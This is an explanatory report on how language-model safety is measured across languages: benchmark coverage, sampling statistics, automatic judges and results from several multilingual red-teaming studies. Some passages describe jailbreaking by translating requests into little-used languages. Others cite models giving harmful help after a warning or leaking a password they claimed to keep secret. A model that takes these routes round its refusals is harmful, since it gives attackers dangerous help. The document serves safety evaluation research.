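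| Factual knowledge | 23 |
| Detecting hate speech | 5 |

XWINO and PAWS-X together cover nine languages. English, French, Japanese and Chinese are in both, Russian and Portuguese are only in XWINO, and German, Spanish and Korean are only in PAWS-X. All except Chinese are among mGPT's 61 training languages, so the two tests cover eight of the 61, or 13%. Five of the eight are Germanic or Romance. Neither test includes any of mGPT's 11 Turkic languages.

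Shliazhko and colleagues tested mGPT in Chinese, although they had not deliberately trained it on the language. It correctly answered at least 60% of factual questions with three options, compared with 33% for guessing. Japanese text, which shares many characters with Chinese, may have helped. Its stories, however, averaged 3 words in Chinese and 39 in English. The researchers attribute the difference to the Chinese writing system, but the lack of Chinese training text could be another reason.

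A model can therefore have some ability in languages that its developers never listed, which matters for safety. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) give the example of Llama 3, an open model that Meta reported red-teaming (testing by trying to make it misbehave) in only eight languages. Other developers have since adapted Llama 3 to Indonesian, which was not one of the eight. Yong and colleagues question whether developers should exempt a language from safety tests because they did not train the assistant in it, since the pretraining data may have included some text in that language.

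Safety tools can have the same problem. DuoGuard, a program that flags harmful text, is built on a model that supports 29 languages. Its developers evaluated it in four, all high-resource, according to *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026).

### Why convenient languages are not a sample

Researchers usually test a language because a dataset exists, translators are available or a colleague can check the results. All of these are more likely for a language with a lot of digital text, which also tends to improve the model's performance. Models therefore probably do better on the tested languages than on the average language. A margin of error can't correct for this, because the usual formulas assume that the languages were chosen at random.

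Even a random choice would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose researchers draw ten languages at random from a long list, and a model passes a safety test in all ten. If a share p of the languages on the list would fail, the probability of drawing ten that pass is

(1 − p)¹⁰

The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

So with only ten results, the model could still fail in up to about 26% of languages at this level of confidence, though the true share may be much lower. If it failed in 10% of languages, it would still pass in all ten randomly chosen ones about 35% of the time.

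| Languages drawn, all passing | Share that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The limit is slightly lower for a short list of languages. If ten languages drawn from mGPT's 61 all pass, up to 14 of the 61 (23%) could still fail. For a long list, one failure among the ten raises the limit from 26% to 39%.

The calculation also assumes that the test in each language gives the right verdict. By the same formula, a model that refuses all of 50 randomly chosen harmful requests in Swahili could still comply with up to 6% of such requests. Testing ten languages with 50 requests each therefore leaves uncertainty about the tested languages as well as the untested ones.

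A random draw from the world's more than 7,000 languages would mostly select languages with few speakers and little digital text. Researchers could instead group languages by resource level and draw some from each group. That would guarantee some low-resource languages, but researchers would need to draw enough languages from each group. If they tested only two languages from a group and both passed, up to 78% of that group could still fail.

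### Counting languages and counting speakers

An evaluation can cover few languages and many people, or the reverse. Here are approximate numbers of native speakers for four languages. The Bengali figure is from Mustafa and Wu, and the others are from the MuBench study.

| Language | Native speakers | Share of the four languages | Share of their speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 230 million | 25% | 93% |
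| Swahili | 16 million | 25% | 6% |
| Estonian | 1.1 million | 25% | 0.4% |
| Icelandic | 0.3 million | 25% | 0.1% |

A test in Bengali alone covers only one of these four languages but 93% of their speakers. Researchers often class Bengali as low-resource despite its many speakers.

The number of native speakers is only a rough guide to how many people are affected. Many more people speak Swahili as a second language than as a first, and many speakers of Icelandic can use an assistant in English. For ordinary users, the relevant figure is how many people write to the model in each language, and mostly only the companies that run the models have that data.

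Deliberate misuse is different, because an attacker can translate a request into a language that almost nobody uses with the model. A single weak language could then be enough, however few people speak it. For this reason the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, recommends testing more languages for jailbreaks than for ordinary use. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

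Even a tested language may be only partly covered. People write in dialects, mix languages within a sentence, or type Arabic in Latin letters. Of the 27 safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review, 18 include only the standard written form of each language.

### Predicting scores in untested languages

Without a random sample of languages, researchers can try to predict a model's score in an untested language from features such as the amount of training text, the script, the language family and how the tokenizer splits words.

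Shliazhko and colleagues looked for such patterns in mGPT's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They tested whether languages in Latin script tend to rank above or below all the others, and calculated the correlation between perplexity and the number of training documents in each language. The p-value is the probability of a pattern at least as strong as the one observed if the feature made no difference.

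| Feature | p-value, mGPT 1.3B | p-value, mGPT 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 0.012 | below 0.001 |
| Number of training documents | 0.137 | 0.307 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, script had a significant effect on perplexity, but corpus size did not. This is weak evidence about either feature, because the researchers averaged perplexity over tokens, which favours languages that the tokenizer cuts into many small pieces. mGPT's tokenizer builds its tokens from bytes, and a letter takes one byte in English, two in Russian and three in Hindi or Burmese. Languages in non-Latin scripts had lower perplexity on average, with Malayalam, Tamil, Hindi and Burmese among the best results. This difference may be largely a product of the tokenizer, rather than a sign that mGPT predicts these languages better than those in Latin script.

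The result for corpus size has other problems. If all 61 languages were in the calculation, the p-values correspond to correlations of only about 0.19 and 0.13. But this type of correlation measures how well a straight line fits the data, and a few languages with very large corpora can dominate it. The test texts also differed between languages. Shliazhko and colleagues note that the text in low-resource languages covers few topics, which could make it easier to predict. Elsewhere in the paper they write that performance depends on corpus size, but their test does not establish this.

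*ChiKhaPo* (2025), a much larger study, points the other way. Chang and Bafna tested six open models on translating single words between English and 2,746 other languages, in both directions. They fitted a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions, to predict the scores. The three most useful features were the direction of translation, whether the model officially supports the language, and the language's resource level. They also tried script, but it ranked lower.

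Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of Wikipedia articles in a language. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 articles therefore helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000, although the gains level off for high-resource languages. A correlation with raw document counts, like the one for mGPT, could easily fail to reveal this pattern.

Word translation is very different from common sense or safety, but it is somewhat related to broader ability. In languages with parallel sentences, Chang and Bafna found a correlation of 0.87 between scores for translating words into English and scores for translating whole sentences into English. For translation from English, the correlation was 0.77. The parallel sentences exist in only 212 languages, so using word scores as a substitute in the other 2,500 assumes that the correlation holds in languages where it hasn't been tested. The word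 lists are also unreliable for many of those languages. The models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and a current assistant may depend less on the same features.

Predicting a language's scores from its family is risky. Chang and Bafna found that Indo-European languages scored consistently higher than Austronesian ones, but Shliazhko and colleagues list Austronesian among the families in which mGPT was most accurate. The two findings are compatible, because the mGPT result probably comes from Indonesian, the only Austronesian language in XCOPA. Indonesian has far more digital text than most other Austronesian languages, so a good score in Indonesian is weak evidence about a relative such as Malagasy.

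The evidence on tokenization is less direct. Qi and colleagues found a link between shared tokens and consistent answers, but it doesn't concern accuracy. Shliazhko and colleagues compared five ways of splitting text by training a small model with each. Splitting text into single characters gave the worst perplexity, and their standard method gave the best. They reported only one average per method, so the experiment doesn't show which languages benefited.

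Differences between tests can also make a prediction wrong. Mustafa and Wu describe a competition to detect hate speech in English, Bengali, Assamese and Bodo, a language of north-eastern India. Bodo had the fewest resources, so a prediction based on resources alone would have put it last. Yet the best system scored 0.85 in Bodo and 0.81 in English, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The people who labelled the Bodo data had agreed with one another much more often, and the items were easier.

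Before relying on a prediction, researchers can hide the scores for some tested languages, predict them from the rest and measure the error. The hidden languages need to resemble the untested ones. A method that predicts Portuguese scores well from French and Spanish may still fail for Yakut, and researchers can't check this with the nine languages in XWINO and PAWS-X.

### Which languages safety researchers study

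To count the languages covered in safety research, Yong and colleagues searched for "safe" and "safety" in the abstracts of papers from the main conferences and workshops on language processing. They read nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and discarded the 28% that were not about the safety of language models. The table covers the remaining papers.

| Year | English only | Other languages or several | Share English only |
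|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

The paper concludes that the gap has widened. In absolute numbers it has, from 5 papers to 83, but the share of papers on English alone has no clear trend, and the early years have too few papers to show one. Research on English and research on other languages both grew quickly, at about the same rate, but English started with more papers.

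Chinese came second, with about a tenth as many papers as English. Most other languages appeared mainly in studies of many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in a single paper, which covered about 30 languages. Such a study can show that a model does badly in Afrikaans, but it rarely has room to explain why or to look for harms specific to Afrikaans speakers.

Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never mention which language they studied, while all the papers on other languages do. A reader could easily mistake a finding about refusals in English for one about refusals in general.

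The search missed papers that use other words, such as "toxicity", and all work published elsewhere. Yong and colleagues chose these conferences because they expected them to cover more languages than the general machine-learning conferences. If they were right, safety research as a whole may be even more concentrated on English.

They also looked at the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. Of the 24 whose developers had published a technical report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming in several languages. Companies may do more than they publish, and newer models have replaced these, so the figures describe reporting practice up to early 2025.

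### Which languages safety benchmarks include

Mustafa and Wu's more recent review covers the tests themselves. It includes 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, 27 for safety and 10 for general ability. At least one low-resource language appears in 24 of them, but only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on such languages, compared with 9 of the 10 ability benchmarks.

The second comparison exaggerates the difference. Mustafa and Wu included the ability benchmarks as examples of good methods, such as collecting data from native speakers, and most of these benchmarks come from projects on African, Indian or Latin American languages, so nine out of ten is not typical of ability benchmarks. The 7 out of 27 is more informative because the review was meant to include safety benchmarks for any language other than English.

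The safety benchmarks largely omit the languages of Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and the languages of much of sub-Saharan Africa. mGPT's training text included Kazakh, Kyrgyz, Tajik, Turkmen and Uzbek, so developers have been building models for Central Asian languages since at least 2022, but they have had few ways to test the models' safety in those languages. Outside the few languages that benchmarks usually cover, the best covered are those for which an institution has funded the work, such as Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali.

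Many of the benchmarks that include other languages rely on translation. One of the best known, MultiJail, consists of 315 English prompts translated into nine languages. Only 8 of the 37 benchmarks consist entirely of text by native speakers, while 25 mix native, translated and machine-generated text. Translated prompts can test whether a refusal learned in English carries over to Bengali, but they can't cover a harm that the writers of the English prompts never thought of. Research for an Indonesian benchmark identified seven categories of such harms, including regional separatism and distortions of Pancasila, the country's state philosophy.

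Writing tests directly in each language takes a lot of work. More than 20 institutions helped build AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages. The work involved helps explain why coverage grows mostly through translation, and why it grows slowly for languages that few researchers speak.

### Plans and promises to test more languages

Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 languages, according to a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum. That is less than 0.3% of the world's languages, though a much larger share of its speakers. Public tests for the most dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks, are especially concentrated in English. AILuminate, a general safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers English, French and Chinese, with five Asian languages planned.

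The brief accepts that nobody can test every language fully and suggests three levels:

- full tests in high-priority languages
- basic tests in a further group
- a minimum standard of safety, with some targeted research, for low-resource languages

Developers would choose the high-priority languages by number of speakers, variety of families and scripts, available resources and the presence of people likely to misuse a model. This would be better than testing whatever has already been translated, because it includes languages for reasons other than convenience. The chosen languages would still not be a random sample, so the 26% calculation would not apply to them. The brief doesn't say which languages belong at each level or what the minimum standard would be.

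One obstacle is a shortage of qualified people. Judging whether an answer in Korean would help someone make a chemical weapon takes a fluent Korean speaker who knows chemistry and, often, permission to handle sensitive material. Companies increasingly keep such tests private, for good reason, since the questions could be dangerous. But this means outsiders can't tell whether a language missing from the public tests is also missing from the private ones. The Forum proposes keeping the questions secret while publishing methods and overall results, and reporting results separately for each language.

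Several companies had already promised wider testing when they signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026. The commitments are voluntary, and the signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian developers, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. The commitments are separate from the New Delhi Declaration, a broader non-binding statement that 88 countries and international organisations adopted at the same summit.

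Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports two commitments: to publish anonymised data on how people use AI, and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South. *The Big Picture*, a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group, gives the next summit as the deadline for the usage data but mentions no deadline for the language tests. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process.

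Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the commitment on languages the first of its kind and credit years of research and advocacy for it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that any commitments at all were a good sign and that he hoped binding agreements would follow. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, objected that child safety, national security and loss of control had come up at the summit but were missing from the official outcome.

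His objection is also relevant to coverage. According to Nolan, the language tests are meant to make models more reliable and accessible outside English-speaking markets. A company could do much of that by testing whether its model understands Yoruba, without testing what it refuses to do in Yoruba.

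## Safety behaviour measured across languages

Before researchers can compare a model's safety across languages, they have to decide which replies to a dangerous request count as safe. The model may refuse, give a warning followed by the instructions, give a harmless answer to a different question, or produce nonsense.

### Five things to measure

Studies of safety in several languages measure one or more of the following:

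- refusal rate: the share of harmful requests that the model declines
- over-refusal rate: the share of harmless requests that it declines, such as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix
- harmfulness: whether a reply would help someone do harm, whatever else it contains
- recognition of abusive text: whether the model can tell hateful or dangerous text from ordinary text
- moral judgement: which option the model picks in a dilemma that has no agreed answer

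A refusal rate alone does not show how safe or useful a model is, because a model that declines every request has a perfect rate but is useless, and many safe replies are not refusals. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes tested two open models. The French reviewers classed about 60% of the French replies as refusals and found more than 80% of the remaining replies acceptable.

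### Replies that make no sense

A model that is weak in a language may answer with gibberish. Such a reply is harmless, but it doesn't show how the model would have responded if it had understood the request. In the joint exercise, one Telugu prompt about privacy asked whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent. The reply described him as a film star, switched to English and placed the actress Reese Witherspoon in Reykjavik.

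Some invented figures for 100 harmful requests show what happens if an evaluator counts nonsense as refusal:

| | English | Language X |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 90 | 30 |
| Harmful answers | 10 | 10 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 60 |
| Safe replies, counting nonsense as refusal | 90% | 90% |
| Harmful share of the replies that make sense | 10% | 25% |

The first percentage shows no gap between the languages, while the second shows a gap of 15 points. The first measures the harm that users can get from the model today. The second better predicts how a later version would behave if it became fluent in language X without more safety training, provided it treated the requests that now get garbled replies like the others. Counting nonsense as refusal also inflates the over-refusal rate, because garbled replies to harmless questions are counted as excessive caution.

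*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models on 400 English prompts and their translations into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. People labelled each reply for comprehension as well as for harmfulness and helpfulness. Most of the models refused less often and gave harmful replies more often in the two Nigerian languages than in English. When replies showed little comprehension but appeared safe, the model had mostly failed to engage with the request. In Yoruba, poor comprehension limited the models' replies more than any safety rule did. In Pidgin, prompts involving cultural stereotypes were the most likely to get a harmful reply.

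Comprehension labels take a lot of work, and an easier method is to use only requests that the model can attempt in every language. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of this kind that runs on a laptop in about two hours. It put 100 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. One program translated the requests and another judged the replies. The study warns that such a test can measure capability instead of safety. Restricting it to requests that the model can attempt in all six languages helps, but leaves few requests. On one of these subsets, the margins of error had upper ends of 30% to 43%, which made them too wide to compare languages.

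### The joint exercise in ten languages

The joint exercise involved nine institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Singapore's institute led it and ran the tests on Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The results identify the models only as Model A and Model B. One model officially supports several languages and the other only English.

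The English test had 699 prompts: 251 attempts at jailbreaking, 148 about private information, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless but resembled the harmful ones. The institutes translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, partly by machine, which gave over 6,000 translated prompts in total. Native speakers checked the translations. A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. People then read the replies, and their verdict replaced the model's where the two differed.

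Model A averaged 85.1% acceptable replies and Model B 73.7%. Model A stayed above 80% in every language and Model B above 60%. All languages were within about 10 to 15 points of English. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 10 points, because the 95% margin of error for an 85% score on 699 prompts is about ±2.6 points.

Both models did best on intellectual property in most languages, and worst on jailbreaking (deliberate attempts to get around a model's refusals). Jailbreaking also tended to succeed more often outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. Japanese and Korean are well-resourced languages, so a large amount of text did not guarantee safe replies. The two models differed by up to 31 points in Swahili, so how safe replies in a language appear depends heavily on the model.

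On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages. English was about 8 points behind the best language for Model A and about 14 points behind for Model B. Reviewers noticed that the English replies often began with a warning and then gave the information anyway. One possible reason is that the models had learned more in English and so could disclose more.

Two of the languages are hard to compare with the rest, because their tests were smaller and contained no jailbreaking prompts:

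- In Farsi, the reviewer found 21 replies out of 496 that were unacceptable although the English reply to the same prompt was fine. Many were safe except for a detail. Asked about a neighbour who made unlicensed guns, the model advised in English to avoid him and call the authorities, but in Farsi to talk to him. Model A also refused harmless questions about intellectual property more readily in Farsi than in English.
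- In Cantonese, an unacceptable reply paired with an acceptable English one was about as common as the reverse. But one model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% in Mandarin, so these results say little about what it would write in Cantonese.

Some of the differences may also come from how reviewers applied the rules. The Cantonese reviewer questioned a rule that allowed detailed help with fake videos of a public figure because the reply included a warning. Under the same rules, a reply with no harmful steps failed because it did not mention an ethical problem. But elsewhere, reviewers rejected replies that gave harmful help after a warning. Vij and colleagues report that over 80% of the differences in verdict between English and other languages came from real differences in the replies. The rest may have come from the reviewers.

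The institutes used one run per language, after finding that repeated runs in English and Japanese gave consistent results. Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese tests themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that Kenya did not repeat the Swahili test, choose the models or define the measures. The 31-point difference in Swahili therefore comes from a single run.

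### Judges that are weak in the language

Reading thousands of replies in ten languages is expensive, so most studies let a language model or a smaller classifier do the judging. If the judge is better in one language than in another, it can create a language gap or hide one. Let h be the true share of harmful replies, s the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The judge then reports a harmful share of

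h · s + (1 − h) · f

Suppose 20% of a model's replies are harmful in both English and Telugu. In English, the judge catches 95% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, so the measured harm rate is 20.6%. In Telugu, it catches 60% and wrongly flags 5%, so the measured rate is 16%. The model appears safer in Telugu only because the judge misses more of the harmful replies.

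In the joint exercise, the automatic judge and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Disagreement between judge and reviewers |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

If all the disagreements went in one direction, the judge's score for Japanese would be off by 18.9 points, more than the gap between English and any other language in the exercise. If they cancelled out, the score would be correct. The exercise avoided this problem by using the human verdicts, but without human reviewers, researchers can't tell how large the error is.

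Japanese has the most disagreement, while Swahili and Malay are among the four languages with 5% or less, so disagreement doesn't simply follow resource levels. Strict human reviewers could also cause it, even where the judge understands the language well.

The most common cause was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the reply because it was factual and contained a warning, but the reviewer rejected it because its level of detail seemed to endorse the idea. In a clearer error, a French prompt told a model to keep a password secret, and the model said it couldn't reveal the password but that it was not "Delta012". The judge recorded a success, although "Delta012" was the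 password.

Refusals are hard to detect because people decline requests differently in different languages. The models' English refusals often began with "I cannot", while their Farsi refusals tended to explain first and decline later, or only to suggest a legal alternative. The judge missed most Farsi refusals that did not come at the start of the reply. Vij and colleagues also observed indirect refusals in French, Japanese and Korean. The French reviewers agreed with the judge about acceptability in 97% of cases, but disagreed about refusals in 8% of cases on two of the three sets of prompts. A judge that looks for blunt English-style refusals will therefore tend to underestimate refusal rates in these languages.

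Developers don't always test how well their safety classifiers classify content in languages other than English. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives results in 14 languages for a model that classifies content according to a written policy. But the model was tested on general knowledge questions, and OpenAI notes that these results do not directly measure how well it classifies content. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* cites evidence that classifiers built mainly for English become much less accurate on prompts fully adapted to African languages.

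Human reviewers can check a sample of the judge's verdicts in each language to estimate s and f. The true harmful share is then

h = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

For the Telugu example, this gives (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.20, the correct value. The correction is unreliable if the sample is small or if s and f are close, and they are most likely to be close in the languages the judge handles worst.

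### LinguaSafe

Early tests found that models were clearly safer in English. *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced XSafety, a benchmark in ten languages, and found that four models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, were much less safe outside English. Replies in Bengali, Hindi and Japanese were the least safe. Adding an instruction to the prompt closed part of the gap, reducing the share of unsafe replies in Russian from 13.0% to 2.7%.

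*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on about 45,000 items in 12 languages. The items combine text collected in each language, translations from English, and translations adapted to local culture. In one part of the test, the model has to pick out the unsafe prompts from a set of five. Severe cases have a weight of 1, medium ones 0.8 and mild ones 0.6. In the other part, the model answers the prompts, and programs decide whether it refused and, if not, whether its reply was unsafe.

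The vulnerability score averages a figure from the first part with the share of unsafe replies in the second. Lower is better.

| Model | English | Average of the other 11 | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.0 | 15.6 | Thai, 5.9 | Hungarian, 28.3 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 21.7 | English, 15.6 | Hungarian, 30.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.4 | 27.6 | English, 17.4 | Thai, 31.5 |
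| DeepSeek V3 | 26.6 | 31.0 | English, 26.6 | Serbian, 33.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 26.7 | 34.3 | English, 26.7 | Bengali, 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.6 | 24.1 | Thai, 20.6 | Russian, 31.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.7 | 32.2 | Vietnamese, 26.8 | Russian, 34.5 |
| Phi-4 | 33.2 | 37.4 | Malay, 31.6 | Bengali, 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 36.4 | Korean, 31.0 | Bengali, 47.0 |

In Ning and colleagues' tests, eight of the nine models did better in English than their average across the other languages, but only four did best in English. DeepSeek V3 was just 0.3 points better in English than in Chinese, and Qwen2.5 7B did better in nine other languages than in English. These scores support a weaker claim than the paper's, which is that most models did significantly better in English than in other languages.

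Resource level explains little of the remaining variation. Ning and colleagues class both Malay and Bengali as low-resource, but eight of the nine models scored better in Malay than in Bengali, Llama by 14 points. Five also scored better in Malay than in Chinese. Item quality may have contributed. Reviewers checked samples of 500 adapted translations after correction and still found errors in 12% of the Bengali items and 3% of the Malay ones. Some items also differ between languages.

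Claude's results show why a low vulnerability score isn't enough to judge a model's safety. Claude was less vulnerable in Arabic and Thai than in English, but it also often treated harmless prompts in those two languages as risky. Ning and colleagues suggest that its training lacked borderline examples in those languages. Claude's figures also need some caution, because its scores average 15.5 by language but 12.0 by type of harm. The two averages should be equal, as they are for the other eight models.

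The score also combines how well a model recognises danger with how safely it behaves. All nine models had fairly low rates of unsafe replies but did worse on the multiple-choice part, so a model may score high because it labels prompts badly rather than because it helps people do harm.

### Literal and localised prompts in four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested whether culturally adapted prompts give different results from literal translations. They prepared two versions of harmful questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected a machine translation for the literal version, and rewrote it to fit local speech and culture, while keeping the harmful intent, for the localised version.

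The team chose not to use an automatic judge, because the models' output in these languages was unstable and ideas of harm vary between cultures. They looked mainly at the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network computes for every token. The models were versions of Mistral, Llama, Qwen2.5 and AfriqueQwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The method has three steps:

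1. Give the model harmful and harmless English prompts and record the hidden state at the last token of each. The average for the harmful prompts minus the average for the harmless ones is the English refusal direction, r.
2. Do the same in another language, which gives a second difference, d.
3. Calculate how much of r is present in d: retained share = (r · d) / (r · r).

For example, if each hidden state had only two numbers, r might be (4, 0) and d might be (1, 2), which would give a retained share of 4/16, or 25%. The share would be 100% if the model separated harmful from harmless prompts in the same way in both languages. The table gives the layer 16 shares for three of the models, first for the literal prompts and then for the localised ones.

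| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

Almost nothing of the English direction remained in the African languages, except for Llama in Swahili. Localising the prompts made much less difference, and the literal and localised directions were nearly identical within each language (cosine similarity between 0.95 and 0.996).

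The link between these shares and the models' behaviour is less certain. The evidence is correlational, because the team did not alter the hidden states to see whether refusals changed. The models also split Amharic into many small fragments, which could distort the hidden states for reasons unrelated to safety.

To connect the hidden states with behaviour, Oppong and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would produce a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani".

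| Language | Literal prompts | Localised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.18% | 0.16% |
| Hausa | 3.57% | 3.95% |
| Swahili | 0.22% | 0.24% |
| Twi | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| Average | 1.05% | 1.15% |

Oppong and colleagues' conclusion that the models fail to begin a refusal in over 98.8% of cases is too strong, because their measure doesn't count refusals in other words or in another language. The study also compares literal prompts with localised ones, so it doesn't measure a gap with English. The two measures also disagree. The researchers describe Hausa as having the weakest transfer in the hidden states, but its refusal probability is at least 15 times that of the other languages.

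Native speakers also read samples of the replies and found copied prompts, corrupted Amharic script and, from AfriqueQwen in Twi, unprompted Bible verses. These are language failures, and counting them as either safe or unsafe would be misleading. But in one case, Mistral gave a coherent, grammatical Swahili reply that helped with a harmful request. Such a reply is much better evidence of a safety failure than a low refusal probability, though a single example can't show how common such replies are.

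### Abusive text and moral dilemmas

In hate-speech detection tests, a model classifies text that somebody else wrote. In 2022, Shliazhko and colleagues tested mGPT and XGLM on this task in five languages, and both models scored close to chance. This is another floor effect, so the results are not evidence of a gap between languages.

Newer tests better reflect how people write. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) introduced SGToxicGuard, a dataset in English, Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish (the everyday English of Singapore). Its premise is that methods for detecting abuse in English miss local usage. A model that handles standard English and Malay well may still fail on Singlish, which borrows from several languages.

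Moral dilemmas have no correct answer to score. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 19 models whom a vehicle should spare when it can't avoid hitting someone. They wrote the dilemmas in over 100 languages and varied the number, age, sex, fitness, social status and species of those at risk. They compared the models' choices with about 40 million human judgements from the Moral Machine, an online experiment with participants from more than 200 countries and territories.

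The models' agreement with human preferences varied significantly between languages. These differences measure agreement with people, not safety. Even a model that gave the same answers in every language would match some populations better than others, because people's preferences differ. A model's choice between two groups of pedestrians is also weak evidence about whether it would refuse to help someone hurt people.

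### What developers report

In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports tests of Claude Fable 5.1 in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The tests cover harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas. Anthropic ran them without a system prompt, as a developer might use the model, and with the system prompt it uses on its website, claude.ai. The figures combine all seven languages.

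| Model | Harmless replies to harmful requests, no instructions | Same, claude.ai | Refusals of harmless requests, no instructions | Same, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Like other averages over languages, these figures can hide poor results in one language. Without instructions, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful reply to 5.33% of harmful requests. If each language had the same number of prompts and all the failures were in one language, the failure rate in that language would be 37%. On claude.ai, the same calculation gives at most 3.3%. The failures are unlikely to be so concentrated, but the combined figures can't rule it out. The 0% rate of needless refusals is more informative, because a combined rate can be zero only if the rate is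 zero in every language tested.

Anthropic grades strictly, so the 5.33% includes many replies that discouraged drug use but gave some practical detail. If the model tends to say more in languages it knows well, English replies could account for part of this figure, as in the privacy results of the joint exercise.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model responds safely to several categories of harmful requests. The prompts represent difficult conversations from real use, chosen because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI therefore warns that the error rates are not typical of everyday use. GPT-6 Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to refuse harmless requests. A test based on real conversations includes what users actually write, but it will probably contain few examples in less widely used languages.

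## Whether testing a few languages overstates safety elsewhere

Anthropic's combined figures for Claude Fable 5.1 are evidence about seven languages, but a reader could easily take them as a statement about the model in general. The argument against doing so runs as follows:

1. A safety test supports a claim only about the languages tested and those to which the result demonstrably carries over.
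2. Most safety tests use a few high-resource languages.
3. Safety behaviour does not reliably carry over from one language to another.
4. A report that a model passed, without the names of the languages, therefore overstates what the test covers.

Safety test results cover only the languages tested. A model may be just as safe in an untested language, or safer, but the test alone gives no reason to believe that it is.

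### Extending a result to another language

Evaluators need a separate reason to extend a safety result to a new language, because they mostly choose which languages to test for convenience. Tests in a single language also generalise, since nobody tries every possible harmful request in English, but evaluators can sample those requests from a large and varied pool.

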